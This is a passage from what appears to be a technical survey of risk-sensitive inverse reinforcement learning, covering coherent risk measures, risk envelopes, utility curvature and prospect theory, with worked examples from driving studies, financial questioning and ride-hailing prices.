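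## Risk aversion as pessimism about probabilities

The methods so far assume that the agent judges an action by its average outcome. A risk-averse agent may instead give bad outcomes more weight than their probability, like the two-state driver who knows that the leader brakes 30% of the time but plans as if it were 50%. To infer this risk aversion, the observer needs a family of risk measures broad enough to fit different people but narrow enough to learn from a few minutes of behaviour.

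### Four axioms

A risk measure ρ turns an uncertain cost Z into one number. In 1999, Artzner and colleagues proposed four conditions that a rational measure of financial risk should meet. A measure that meets all four is called coherent.

| Axiom | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If Z ≤ Z′ in every outcome, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′) | An option that never costs more is no riskier |
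| Translation invariance | ρ(Z + a) = ρ(Z) + a | A sure extra cost of a adds exactly a |
| Positive homogeneity | ρ(λZ) = λρ(Z) for λ ≥ 0 | Doubling every cost doubles the risk |
| Subadditivity | ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′) | Combining two risks never makes them worse |

The average meets all four conditions, but some popular measures don't. Value-at-risk at 95% is the smallest amount that the cost has at least a 95% chance of not exceeding. Suppose each of two independent gambles has a 4% chance of a cost of 100. Each has a value-at-risk of zero, but together they have a 7.8% chance of costing at least 100, so their combined value-at-risk is 100, which violates subadditivity.

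Positive homogeneity is the hardest axiom to accept as a description of people. Someone may take a gamble with pocket money but refuse the same gamble scaled up to a month's pay. A coherent risk measure can't represent this difference unless the cost function makes large losses more than proportionally bad.

### Conditional value-at-risk

The best-known coherent measure after the average is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). At level α, it is the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 1 it equals the average over all outcomes, and as α approaches zero it approaches the worst possible cost.

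The table gives invented costs for a driver who has to choose between staying near the leader and staying far.

| Leader's manoeuvre | Probability | Cost of staying near | Cost of staying far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes | 0.3 | 10 | 2 |
| Changes lanes | 0.1 | 2 | 4 |
| Speeds up | 0.3 | 1 | 6 |
| Holds its course | 0.3 | 0 | 4 |
| Average | | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CVaR at 50% | | 6.6 | 5.2 |

For staying near, the worst half consists of all the braking (0.3), all the lane changes (0.1) and a third of the speeding up (0.1). The CVaR is therefore (0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 1) / 0.5 = 6.6. A risk-neutral driver stays near, while a driver who minimises CVaR at 50% stays far.

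CVaR is also an ordinary average with altered probabilities. For staying near, the 6.6 comes from giving braking a probability of 0.6, lane changes and speeding up 0.2 each, and holding course zero. For staying far, speeding up gets 0.6. In general, CVaR at level α is the average under the least favourable probabilities that can be reached by multiplying each original probability by at most 1/α. The driver expects braking when considering staying near and speeding up when considering staying far, whereas someone with a single mistaken belief would apply the same wrong probabilities to both options.

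### The worst average over a set of probabilities

Artzner and colleagues proved that every coherent risk measure works in this way when there are finitely many outcomes. Their representation theorem states that ρ is coherent exactly when there is a closed, convex set P of probability distributions such that

ρ(Z) = max over q in P of Σ q(i) × Z(i)

The set P is the risk envelope. An agent with a coherent risk measure behaves as if an opponent could see the agent's action and then pick any probabilities in the envelope. If the envelope contains only the true probabilities, the agent is risk-neutral. If it contains every possible distribution, the agent considers only the worst outcome.

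For the driver who faces only braking or no braking, the envelope is a range of braking probabilities. Only its upper end matters, because braking is always the worse outcome. CVaR at 60% puts the upper end at 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, which is the weight in the earlier example.

The observer can therefore infer the agent's attitude to risk by looking for the envelope itself, without guessing a formula such as CVaR in advance.

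### Risk and ambiguity

An envelope can also describe an agent who doesn't know the probabilities. Decision theorists call a situation risky if the probabilities are known and ambiguous if they are not. Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn example shows why the difference matters. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people choose to draw from the first urn when offered $10 for drawing a red ball, and they still choose it when the $10 is for a black ball instead.

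No single belief about the second urn can explain both choices, because the first suggests a belief that fewer than half its balls are red, and the second a belief that fewer than half are black. A utility function can't explain them either, because with only two prizes, $10 and nothing, anyone who maximises expected utility picks the urn with the better chance of winning.

*Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains the choices with an envelope in which the share of red balls in the second urn could be anything from 0 to 1. The worst average prize is then zero, compared with $5 for the first urn. A much smaller envelope would also explain the choices. If a person considers any share from 40% to 60% possible, the worst average prize is $4 for either colour, which is still less than $5.

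An inferred envelope may therefore reflect either a dislike of risk or uncertainty about the odds. Singh and colleagues point out that both interpretations fit their driving study, since participants had to estimate the odds themselves.

### Cutting pieces off the set of possibilities

*Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models* (Majumdar, Singh and colleagues, 2017) shows how to infer an envelope from demonstrations. In the simplest case, the observer knows the cost of each action under every manoeuvre, and the agent makes a single choice without mistakes. The observer starts with the probability simplex, the set of all possible distributions over the manoeuvres. With three manoeuvres, the simplex is a triangle, and each corner represents certainty that a particular manoeuvre will occur. The observer then uses each demonstration to cut off a piece that can't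 belong to the envelope.

Suppose a driver has to choose a gap u before knowing whether the leader will brake. The ideal gap is 6 car lengths if the leader brakes and 2 if it doesn't, and the cost is the squared distance from the ideal. If the driver plans with a braking probability of q, the best gap is 2 + 4q. A risk-neutral driver who knows that the true probability is 0.3 leaves 3.2 car lengths. The observer sees a gap of 3.6 and proceeds in three steps:

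1. Find the probabilities under which the observed action would be the best one, using the KKT conditions. In this example, only q = 0.4 qualifies.
2. Among these, find the highest average cost of the observed action. Here it is 0.4 × 2.4² + 0.6 × 1.6² = 3.84.
3. Remove every distribution under which the observed action has a higher average cost than this. Here, that removes all braking probabilities above 0.4.

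The first two steps form a linear program, because the conditions and the average cost are linear in the probabilities. The cut never removes part of the true envelope. Some distribution in the envelope makes the observed action optimal and gives it the agent's worst average cost, so the figure from the second step is at least that high. Therefore, no distribution in the envelope can give the action an average cost above that figure.

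With more manoeuvres, many distributions may make the observed action optimal. The linear program then uses the one with the highest expected cost, so the cut may remove less than it could. The remaining set is therefore usually too large, and the observer tends to overestimate the agent's pessimism. In a simulation with ten state variables, five controls and three possible disturbances, the remaining set closely matched the true envelope after about 20 demonstrations.

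### When the predictions converge

Singh and colleagues proved that the predicted actions eventually match the agent's exactly under these conditions:

- The observer knows the costs, and the agent always acts optimally.
- The demonstrations come arbitrarily close to every state in the region of interest.
- The costs vary continuously with the state and are strictly convex in the action, so each state has a single best action.
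- For each disturbance, the actions that cost less than any given amount form a bounded set.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the observer will find the true envelope. In the example, the remaining range is 0 to 0.4, but the driver's true range might be 0.3 to 0.4. The lower end would affect the driver's choice only if the driver would benefit from the leader braking, for instance if the leader had pulled far ahead. Until the observer sees such a situation, both ranges predict the same gaps. Singh and colleagues leave convergence without convexity as an open question.

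A single lapse permanently distorts the estimate, as it does in the earlier methods that assume exact optimality. If the driver once carelessly leaves a gap of 3.2, they will look risk-neutral or bolder from then on. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't restore possibilities it has ruled out, so it also misjudges people who change their driving style partway through.

### Inferring costs and envelope together

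Usually the observer doesn't know the costs either. Suppose the cost is a weighted sum of features, with non-negative weights c that add up to 1. Scaling the weights this way loses no generality, because of positive homogeneity. The average cost contains products of unknowns, v(j) × c(h), where v(j) is the probability of manoeuvre j and c(h) is the weight on feature h. These products would make the problem nonlinear, so the observer treats each one as a new variable, z(j, h). The problem is then a linear program again, and each demonstration removes part of the set of possible z.

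The observer can predict behaviour directly from z. To separate the costs from the envelope, the observer sums the table of z values over manoeuvres to get the feature weights, since the probabilities add up to 1, and over features to get the probabilities.

This separation is only approximate because the linear program allows tables that are not products of probabilities and weights. Both tables below give braking a probability of 0.4 and each feature a weight of 0.5.

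| | True product: collision | True product: lagging behind | Not a product: collision | Not a product: lagging behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader brakes | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Leader doesn't brake | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

In the second table, the driver cares only about collisions when the leader brakes and mostly about lagging behind when it doesn't. No fixed weights produce this pattern. Excluding such tables would make the problem non-convex and much harder to solve.

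Singh and colleagues suggest checking that the corners of the set of possible z all give similar cost weights, and that each corner is close to a true product. In a simulation with three features and 200 demonstrations, the inferred weights clustered near the true ones.

### Planning several manoeuvres ahead

Each choice a driver makes affects the next. Majumdar and colleagues divided the time around each manoeuvre into a "prepare" phase, in which the driver moves to a position from which any manoeuvre is manageable, and a "react" phase, in which the driver responds to the one that occurred.

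In their model, nothing is uncertain during the react phase, so attitude to risk can't affect how the driver reacts. They therefore inferred the cost weights from the reactions alone, using an ordinary IRL method, and then inferred the envelope from the preparations. The observer can't see how the driver would have reacted to manoeuvres that didn't occur, but can calculate these reactions from the inferred costs.

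This works if the driver looks only one manoeuvre ahead. With two or more, each unseen reaction contains further plans for unseen manoeuvres, and the problem becomes intractable. Singh and colleagues therefore fixed the directions of the envelope's faces in advance and inferred only their positions. In the driving study, this meant inferring an upper and a lower limit on the probability of each manoeuvre. They also restricted the driver's choices to a short list of typical trajectories.

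Finally, they replaced exact optimality with a softmax policy, so that one careless move no longer excludes the true envelope. The driver's assessment of a trajectory u is

τ(u) = ρ[ cost of u + softmin over u′ of τ′(u′) ]

where τ′ is the same assessment one manoeuvre later, and softmin f is −log Σ exp(−f), a smooth version of the minimum. The driver follows the softmax policy with −τ in place of Q, and the observer fits the cost weights and limits by maximum likelihood.

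The risk measure applies again at each stage, so pessimism compounds. If braking has a true probability of 0.3 and a driver gives it a weight of 0.5, the driver gives two brakings in a row a weight of 0.25, nearly three times their true probability of 0.09.

The extended method works with imperfect driving and longer plans, but the inferred set is no longer guaranteed to contain the true envelope, and the convergence theorem doesn't apply.

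### Ten drivers in a simulator

Singh and colleagues tested this version on the ten participants who followed an erratic car. Each participant practised for about a minute, then drove for one minute to provide training data and another for test data. The comparison model, maximum-entropy IRL, used the same cost features and planning horizon but assumed that drivers were risk-neutral and knew the true probabilities.

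The risk-sensitive model predicted the gap to the leader better for all ten participants, with errors 3% to 22% smaller and about 11% smaller on average. The largest improvement was for the cautious driver who stayed about six car lengths behind. That driver's inferred envelope for the probability of braking ran from 0.5 to 0.85, while the true probability was 0.3. For the driver who stayed about three car lengths behind, the envelope showed no clear bias, and the two models predicted about equally well.

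Another participant's envelope is harder to interpret. The risk-sensitive model reduced the errors by 13%, partly because it predicted that this driver would often brake early to keep a safe distance. Yet under the inferred envelope, the leader was very unlikely to brake, and only the probability that the leader would speed up was uncertain. A driver who hardly expected the leader to brake would have little reason to brake early. So even when the model predicts well, the envelope may not describe what the driver is thinking.

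The risk-neutral model did clearly better for the cautious driver on four occasions, all with a gap of about five or six car lengths. The risk-sensitive model predicted too little acceleration once, too little braking once, and braking about one manoeuvre too early twice. Singh and colleagues attribute these errors to slight overfitting and suggest that more training data would help. When the gap was under four car lengths and a crash was a real danger, the risk-sensitive model correctly predicted braking with a probability of about 0.89. The risk-neutral model's predictions were erratic, and some would have closed the gap further.

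For the cautious driver, the two models inferred similar cost weights. The penalty for lagging behind was 52% of the total weight in one and 56% in the other. Singh and colleagues conclude that adjusting the costs can't replace a risk measure. But their cost features penalised every gap above 2.5 metres, a distance at which the cars almost touch, so neither model could represent a driver who simply likes more room. The study shows that a risk measure improves predictions with these features, but the driver's caution could still come from a dislike of being close to other cars.

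Majumdar and colleagues had already run a simpler experiment with ten participants, a joystick and a leader that changed speed or direction every two seconds. A bar on the screen counted down to each change. The most cautious participant dropped back just before each change and closed the gap afterwards, which the risk-neutral model failed to predict. The risk-sensitive model was more accurate for eight of the ten participants, in some cases by about 30%. For one of the other two, its error was about twice that of the risk-neutral model, 11.6 compared with 5.6. That participant's inferred envelope covered almost the whole simplex, so the model treated the driver as someone who always prepared for the worst outcome.

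### Choosing informative situations

An envelope stays too large if the demonstrations keep cutting it in the same place. Chen and colleagues addressed this by letting the observer control the leading car. For each possible manoeuvre, their method estimates the direction in which the driver's next action would cut the simplex. It then favours manoeuvres whose cuts would differ most from those that have already shrunk the envelope.

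They tested the method on six randomly generated control problems with simulated experts, repeating each test 30 times. The predictions improved faster and varied less between repetitions than with randomly chosen disturbances. They didn't run this comparison with people, because participants tend to change their driving style between sessions. Instead, they recorded a person following a car that chose its manoeuvres at random, and checked what their method would have chosen at the moment that revealed most about the driver. It would have chosen the manoeuvre they considered most informative with a probability of 0.42, and another with 0.38, so this is weak evidence that the method would have helped.

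The approach also assumes that the envelope stays the same while the observer measures it, but Chen and colleagues accept that people adapt to what they see. This is a particular problem here because an observer who makes the leader brake more often gives the driver a reason to expect more braking.

### Asking questions

If the observer can fully design the choices, the task resembles an interview. *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal, 2023) is motivated by automated financial advisers, which need to learn a client's attitude to risk from a few questions. In its method, the observer starts with a finite list of candidates, each consisting of a cost function and a mixture of CVaRs at different levels.

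One question can distinguish between two candidate CVaR levels. Suppose a client has to choose between a 50% chance of losing $50 and a 20% chance of losing $100. At a level of 50%, the CVaRs are $50 and $40, so a client who minimises CVaR takes the second gamble. At a level of 20%, they are $50 and $100, so the client takes the first.

Cheng and colleagues proved that such a question exists for any two different candidates, under mild technical conditions, one of which is that there are at least three possible costs. With only two, every client chooses the option with the smaller chance of the higher cost, so their answers don't depend on how risk-averse they are.

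After each answer, the observer calculates every candidate's regret, which is how much more risk the chosen option carries than the best option, as measured by that candidate. A candidate's weight is proportional to exp(−k × total regret), where k sets how fast the observer learns. If the observer asks randomly generated questions, all the weight eventually moves to the true candidate. The observer can speed this up by asking the question on which the two leading candidates disagree most.

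In simulations with 36 candidates, the observer took up to 5,000 rounds to converge with random questions and far fewer with the designed ones. A larger k speeds up learning, but if it is too large, the observer may settle on the wrong candidate. When the true attitude wasn't on the list, the observer settled on the closest candidate with the designed questions but failed to reach a decision with random ones.

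Cheng and colleagues also extended the method to sequences of choices, which required more rounds because the observer has to infer the client's discount factor too. The simulated clients always answered perfectly, so the results don't show how many questions a real client would need. A real client might misread a question or answer inconsistently, and Cheng and colleagues suggest handling such mistakes with a probabilistic model of the answers.

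### When the reward itself varies

More recent work takes the agent's attitude to risk as given and infers how much the rewards vary. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) treats the reward for each action as a random quantity with an unknown distribution. Methods that use only average rewards can't distinguish a reliable reward from a variable one with the same average.

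Their method compares whole distributions of total reward. The expert's total dominates the learner's if, for every threshold z, the expert is no more likely to fall below z. The observer looks for reward distributions that keep violations of this condition small, as measured by

∫ max[ F_expert(z) − F_learner(z), 0 ] dz

where F(z) is the probability that the total reward is z or less. Meanwhile, the learner improves its own policy according to a risk measure that the observer has chosen in advance, usually the average of the worst 5% of total rewards.

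In a small grid world, a simulated risk-averse agent could go to a goal with a reliable reward or one with a variable reward. It chose the reliable one on nine trips out of ten. From these trips, the method inferred that both goals were valuable and that one varied more, while Bayesian IRL did not detect the variation. The result depends on the assumed attitude to risk, because an observer who took the agent to be risk-neutral could explain the same trips by a lower average reward at the variable goal.

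Wu and colleagues also used recordings of freely moving mice. The mice's rewards are unknown, but an earlier study had measured their dopamine, a brain chemical linked to reward. The average rewards inferred from behaviour correlated with dopamine levels at about 0.3, which is modest but higher than when they treated each reward as a fixed number. In a test with a simulated hopping robot that risked a large random penalty for leaning too far, the method scored 886 after learning from ten demonstrations, close to the expert's 892, while behavioural cloning scored 346.

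The experts in the robot tests were trained to be risk-averse, and the observer assumed a similar attitude. On another simulated robot, the method scored about 3,540 when it used the worst 5% of outcomes, 2,851 when it used the worst 90%, which is nearly risk-neutral, and 445 when it used a strongly risk-seeking measure. An observer who doesn't know the agent's attitude to risk would have to infer that too, a problem Wu and colleagues leave to future work.

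## Risk aversion as the curvature of a utility function

The pessimistic agents of the last section changed the probabilities and left the costs alone. Economists usually keep the true probabilities and instead assume that an outcome's utility rises less than in proportion to its size.

### Expected utility

Let G be the total reward from a gamble, which takes the value G(i) with probability p(i). John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that an agent whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions behaves as if it maximised expected utility:

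E[U(G)] = Σ over i of p(i) × U(G(i))

The agent is risk-neutral if the utility function U is a straight line, risk-averse if U is concave, and risk-seeking if U is convex. Adding a constant to U or multiplying it by a positive number does not change the agent's choices.

Suppose a person can have €50 for sure or a 40% chance of €150, which is worth €60 on average. If U is the square root of the amount, the sure option has a utility of 7.07 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.4 × 12.25, or 4.90. The person takes the €50, and would even prefer a sure €25 to the gamble.

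The Arrow–Pratt measure, after the economists Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt, expresses how strongly U curves at a given level of wealth x:

A(x) = −U″(x) / U′(x)

Dividing by the slope U′ removes the arbitrary scale of U. An agent will pay about A(x)/2 times the variance of a small fair gamble to avoid it. For the utility function U(x) = √x, A(x) is 1/(2x), so a person with €100 would pay about 25 cents to avoid a coin flip that wins or loses €10, and a person with €1,000 would pay about 2.5 cents.

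Three forms are common because each has a single parameter to infer.

| Form | What the agent maximises | Arrow–Pratt measure |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | average of −exp(−ax) | a, at every level of wealth |
| Power | average of x^(1−η)/(1−η), or of log x if η = 1 | η/x, which falls as wealth rises |
| Mean-variance | average of x, minus a/2 times its variance | a, if outcomes are normally distributed |

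An agent with exponential utility makes the same choice about a gamble whether rich or poor, while an agent with power utility, such as the square root, accepts larger gambles as wealth grows. Mean-variance is popular in finance because it needs only averages, variances and covariances. It agrees exactly with exponential utility when outcomes are normally distributed, but can give unreasonable answers when they are not. With a = 0.01, a mean-variance agent would refuse a free ticket with a 1% chance of winning €1,000, because the penalty for variance (49.5) exceeds the average prize (10). An agent with exponential utility and the same a would value the ticket at about €1.

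### Caution about small sums

A utility function over total wealth can't easily explain why people are cautious when little is at stake. Suppose someone turns down a coin flip that loses $100 or wins $110. Winning $110 would then add no more utility than losing $100 would take away, so a dollar is worth at least 9% less to them when they are $110 richer than when they are $100 poorer. If they would turn down the same bet at any level of wealth, the value of a dollar falls by at least 9% with every $210 they gain. With $10,000 more, they would value an extra dollar at most about 1% as much as before.

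Matthew Rabin (2000) proved in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* that such a person must also refuse a coin flip that loses $1,000, however large the prize. With exponential utility, for example, an agent with a = 0.00091 is indifferent to the first bet. Losing L dollars multiplies the agent's utility, which is always negative, by exp(aL), and even an infinite prize can only raise utility to zero. The agent therefore refuses the coin flip whatever the prize if exp(aL)/2 is more than 1, which is true for every loss above about $763.

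Almost nobody is that cautious, so an observer who fits a utility function over wealth to people's choices about small gambles will predict their choices about large ones badly. The argument assumes that people add each gamble to their total wealth, so it doesn't apply to people who consider each gamble separately.

### Gains, losses and reference points

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory (1979) assumes that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as what they have now or what they expected to get. Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual value function for an outcome y and a reference point y₀:

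v(y) = k₊ × (y − y₀)^ζ₊ if y is above y₀

v(y) = −k₋ × (y₀ − y)^ζ₋ otherwise

People are loss-averse if k₋ is larger than k₊, so that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. Loss aversion can explain caution about small sums without Rabin's absurd consequence. With k₋ = 2, k₊ = 1 and both exponents equal to 1, a person turns down the coin flip to lose $100 or win $110, but accepts one that risks $1,000 for any prize above $2,000.

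In experiments with one-off choices, both exponents are typically below 1, which means people are risk-averse about gains and risk-seeking about losses. With exponents of 0.5, a person prefers a sure €50 to a 40% chance of €150, but prefers a 40% chance of losing €150 to a sure loss of €50. Prospect theory also assumes that people distort probabilities, for example by giving rare events too much weight.

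The reference point also makes choices harder for an observer to interpret. Suppose the same person, with k₋ = 2 and k₊ = 1, had counted on getting €100. The sure €50 is now a loss of €50, with a value of −14.1, while the gamble has a value of −9.2. The person therefore takes the gamble, although neither the offer nor the value function has changed. An observer who doesn't know what the person expected could attribute this choice to a taste for risk instead of disappointment.

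### Why past earnings matter

If an agent's utility function over the total reward from a sequence of choices is curved, its actions can depend on what it has already earned. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, illustrate this with a choice between a sure €50 and a gamble that pays either €150 or nothing. They expect most people to take the €50 if they have earned nothing so far, but to gamble if they have already earned €1,000.

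A square-root utility function produces this pattern if the chance of winning is 40%. For a person who has €1,000, the sure option has a utility of 32.40 and the gamble has an expected utility of 32.54. The preference switches from the sure option to the gamble at a wealth of about €70. If a recording showed only the current state, both choices would appear in the same state, and an observer using a softmax model would attribute the difference to noise.

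The agent only needs to remember how much money it has earned, not how it earned it. Nicole Bäuerle and Ulrich Rieder showed in 2014 that adding this running total to the state turns the problem back into an ordinary Markov decision process. With exponential utility, the agent doesn't even need the total, because past earnings y multiply the utility of every option by the same factor, exp(−ay), and so don't affect the choice.

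An agent can lose substantial expected utility by ignoring its past earnings. In one of Lazzati and Metelli's examples, the agent has earned either 0 or 1, with equal probability, when it must choose between a sure 0.5 and a gamble with about a 65% chance of 1. Under their utility function, whose values range from 0 to 4, every policy that ignores past earnings has an expected utility of about 2.6, while gambling only after earning 1 gives 3.0. Their proof puts this gap at 0.5 rather than 0.4, but the equation for that figure has no real solution.

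### The set of compatible utilities

Lazzati and Metelli model the agent as choosing the policy that maximises

E[ U(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H) ]

where H is the number of steps and each reward lies between 0 and 1. U is continuous and strictly increasing, with U(0) = 0 and U(H) = H to fix its scale. The agent never makes mistakes. The observer knows the rewards and tries to infer U, a task that Lazzati and Metelli call utility learning. They leave the harder problem of inferring both the rewards and U to future work.

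If nothing in the environment is random, U makes no difference, because every increasing function ranks guaranteed totals in the same order. The observer can therefore learn about risk aversion only from choices with uncertain outcomes.

Even then, a choice reveals little. In one example with two steps, the agent can choose between these distributions of total reward:

| Total reward | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
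|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen action | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Rejected action | 20% | 80% | 0% |

The chosen action has the lower average, 1.35 compared with 1.4, so the agent isn't risk-neutral. Comparing expected utilities gives

U(2) − U(1.5) ≥ 2 × [U(1.5) − U(1)]

From this choice, the observer learns that going from 1.5 to 2 is worth at least twice as much to the agent as going from 1 to 1.5, but learns nothing about how U curves between 0 and 1. Every utility function that satisfies this inequality is in the feasible set.

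### Three ways to be misled by one environment

Lazzati and Metelli prove that the compatible utilities can lead to very different results in each of the main uses of an inferred utility. In all their examples below, the agent takes two steps, so U(2) = 2.

A utility function that fits an agent's past choice can still fail to predict its next one. Suppose an agent prefers equal chances of 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1 to equal chances of 0.25 and 0.75. With U(0) = 0, this choice is optimal whenever U(1) is at least U(0.25) + U(0.75). If U(0.25) is 0.01 and U(1) is 1.99, then U(0.75) could be 0.02 or 0.99. Suppose the rejected option is then replaced with a 30% chance of 1 and a 70% chance of nothing, which has an expected utility of 0.60. The option the agent originally chose has an expected utility of 0.51 if U(0.75) is 0.02, so the agent should switch, but 0.75 if U(0.75) is 0.99, so it should not.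 The same can happen if the rewards change instead of the probabilities.

Imitating an agent by maximising an inferred utility can fail even if the environment stays the same. Suppose an agent takes a sure 0.5 instead of a 9% chance of 1. One utility compatible with this choice gives both options the same expected utility, so a learner that maximises it may choose the gamble. If the agent's true utility is 1.099 for a total of 0.5 and 1.1 for a total of 1, the gamble's expected utility is one unit lower than the sure option's. Copying the agent's actions directly would avoid this error.

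The simplest case in which evaluation fails is when an agent can collect the maximum reward of 2 for certain. It will do so whatever its utility function, so its behaviour is compatible with both U(1) = 0.1 and U(1) = 1.1. The observer can't tell whether the agent would find an outcome of 1 nearly worthless or more than half as good as the maximum.

These failures come partly from assuming an agent that never errs, since a softmax agent's mistakes would also show how close the options are.

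### Finding the curve with many environments

An observer who sees the same agent in several environments can keep only the utilities compatible with the agent's behaviour in all of them. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this identifies the exact U if the observer sees every optimal policy for every possible combination of transition probabilities and rewards. Their result requires a problem with at least three states, two actions and two steps.

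Their proof uses a standard gamble, a common method in decision analysis. The agent chooses between a sure total and a gamble between a higher and a lower total. The observer varies the chance q of the higher total until the agent is indifferent, which shows how far the utility of the sure total lies between the other two. The gambling action always earns the same reward in the first step, so the observer can't set up a direct gamble between 0 and the maximum H. Three linked gambles solve this problem:

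U(1.5) = q₁ × H + (1 − q₁) × U(1)

U(1) = q₂ × U(1.5) + (1 − q₂) × U(0.5)

U(0.5) = q₃ × U(1)

For example, if H is 2 and the agent is indifferent at 54%, 57% and 71%, then U(1) is about 1.4, which fits a square-root curve scaled to reach 2. The observer can then find each remaining point on the curve with one gamble.

This is more like interviewing someone than observing their everyday life. People rarely face a long series of gambles that differ only in their odds, and those who are indifferent seldom show it by choosing both options. Even so, a limited set of environments would narrow the range of possible curves.

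### Two algorithms

For finite data, Lazzati and Metelli developed one algorithm that tests a given utility and another that finds a compatible one. Both round the running total to a grid, because the number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps. They also assume that the observer can sample the environment's transitions at will.

CATY-UL tests a candidate utility in four steps:

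1. Estimate the transition probabilities from samples.
2. Use the demonstrations to estimate how often the agent ends with each total, and calculate the average utility of these totals.
3. Find the highest expected utility that any policy could achieve, with the running total as part of the state.
4. Subtract the second figure from the third, add up the differences over all environments, and accept the candidate if the sum is at most Δ.

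Setting Δ above zero allows for some suboptimal behaviour, like the limits on suboptimality discussed earlier. With enough data, the algorithm is very likely to correctly classify every candidate whose true sum is more than ε away from Δ. Halving ε requires about four times as many demonstrations for a single candidate, and about sixteen times as many to guarantee correct answers for a whole set of candidates at once.

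TRACTOR-UL starts with a guess at U and finds the best policy for it. It then compares how often this policy and the agent reach each total. It lowers U at totals the policy reaches more often and raises U at totals the agent reaches more often. After each change, it moves U to the nearest function that never decreases and isn't too steep. The final answer is the average of all the guesses, which is provably close to the feasible set after enough rounds. Like Abbeel and Ng's feature matching, this method can find parameters that explain the behaviour but aren't the true ones.

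In simulations with up to 1,000 states and 20 actions, larger problems didn't need more rounds, although each round took longer. Adding environments increased the number of rounds.

### Fifteen people and a five-step game

Lazzati and Metelli tested their model on 15 members of their lab, who considered a game with four levels and five steps. A player starts at the second level and chooses among three actions at each step. At the second level, staying put pays €30. Trying to climb pays nothing but has a one-in-three chance of reaching the next level, where the payments are higher. The third action pays €60 but has a one-in-five chance of dropping the player a level. At the top level, the third action pays €1,000.

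The participants, who knew all the rules, said what they would do in 33 situations that differed in level, step and money already earned. Ten of the 15 gave answers that depended on past earnings, which no model based only on the current level and step can reproduce. But a careless answer to one question would also make a participant's choices appear to depend on earnings. Lazzati and Metelli don't report repeating any questions, so we can't tell how many of the ten had a consistent preference.

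They also compared four utility functions by how far each participant's policy fell short of the best possible one. One was the participant's own, which came from eight standard-gamble questions. In each, the participant named the chance of winning €5,000 that they considered as good as a given sure amount.

| Utility function | Average shortfall |
|---|---|
| Square root (risk-averse) | 13% |
| Participant's own, from standard gambles | 22% |
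| Straight line (risk-neutral) | 28% |
| Square (risk-seeking) | 45% |

Lazzati and Metelli conclude that a square-root utility function describes the participants better than risk neutrality does. However, the measure favours concave functions. Suppose a player takes a guaranteed €72 when a guaranteed €100 was available, so risk plays no part. The shortfall in utility is 28% if the utility function is linear, 15% if it is a square root and 48% if it is a square. These figures are close to the averages in the table, so the comparison is weak evidence that the participants were risk-averse.

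More surprisingly, the square root gave a smaller shortfall for 12 of the 15 participants than the utility function derived from their own answers to the standard gambles. Lazzati and Metelli suggest that people can't easily apply their attitude to one-off gambles to a five-step plan, and that the square root may happen to suit this game. Whatever the reason, an observer shouldn't assume that answers to simple gambles will predict behaviour in longer problems. For two participants, all four functions fitted almost perfectly, so their answers in the game revealed hardly anything about their attitude to risk.

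The study was small, and the participants had enough background to understand a Markov decision process. They only described what they would do in the game, without playing it, and no money was at stake. The analysis also treated the euro amounts as the true rewards, but a problem such as driving has no equivalent amounts.

### A value function inside a softmax policy

Ratliff and Mazumdar avoid dependence on past earnings by applying the value function at each step instead of to the total. Their agent compares what happens with what it expected. If it takes action a in state s, receives r and arrives in s′, the surprise is r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a). The action value Q is the number that makes the average value of this surprise zero:

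E[ v( r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ) ] = 0

If v is a straight line through zero, this is the ordinary Bellman equation. If losses count double and v is otherwise straight, a coin flip that loses 100 or wins 110 has a value of −30. Relative to −30, the gain is 140 and the loss is 70, which balance once the loss is doubled.

This form of loss aversion can produce exactly the same behaviour as pessimism. For the two-state driver who stays near the leader, an emergency is a loss and continued cruising is a gain. If losses count 7/3 times as much as gains, the true 30% chance of braking has the same effect as the pessimistic driver's weight of 50%. The loss-averse and pessimistic drivers would then have the same action values and make the same choices.

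Ratliff and Mazumdar assume the observer knows the rewards and transition probabilities. They infer the parameters of v by adjusting them until a softmax policy makes the demonstrations as probable as possible. The direction of each adjustment depends on how the parameters change Q, which they calculate by solving a second equation similar to Bellman's. The usual prospect-theory function is infinitely steep at the reference point when the exponents are below 1, so they introduce a slightly smoothed version. The method could infer γ and β too, but in their tests they fixed γ at 0.95, β at 4 and the reference point at zero.

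The first test of the method used simulated agents moving through a grid. With 1,000 trajectories per agent, the learned policies differed from the true ones by about 1 to 5 percentage points on average. Another test fitted an exponential value function to an agent that had a prospect-theory one. The error was 5.4 points, compared with 1.5 for the correct type of function, yet both fitted functions reproduced the agent's most likely path. Reproducing that path is therefore poor evidence that a fitted value function is the right one.

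The second test involved a passenger in Washington, D.C., who wants a ride at 5 a.m. and decides every three minutes whether to accept the current price or wait. The fare could be 1, 1.4, 1.8 or 2.2 times the normal one. Ratliff and Mazumdar estimated how the price changes from two weeks of Uber data collected in November 2016. For example, a normal fare had an 88% chance of staying the same for the next three minutes. They also used Uber's data on travel times, which averaged about 40 minutes for this trip. The passenger's satisfaction with the ride fell steadily with waiting, at a rate the researchers chose.

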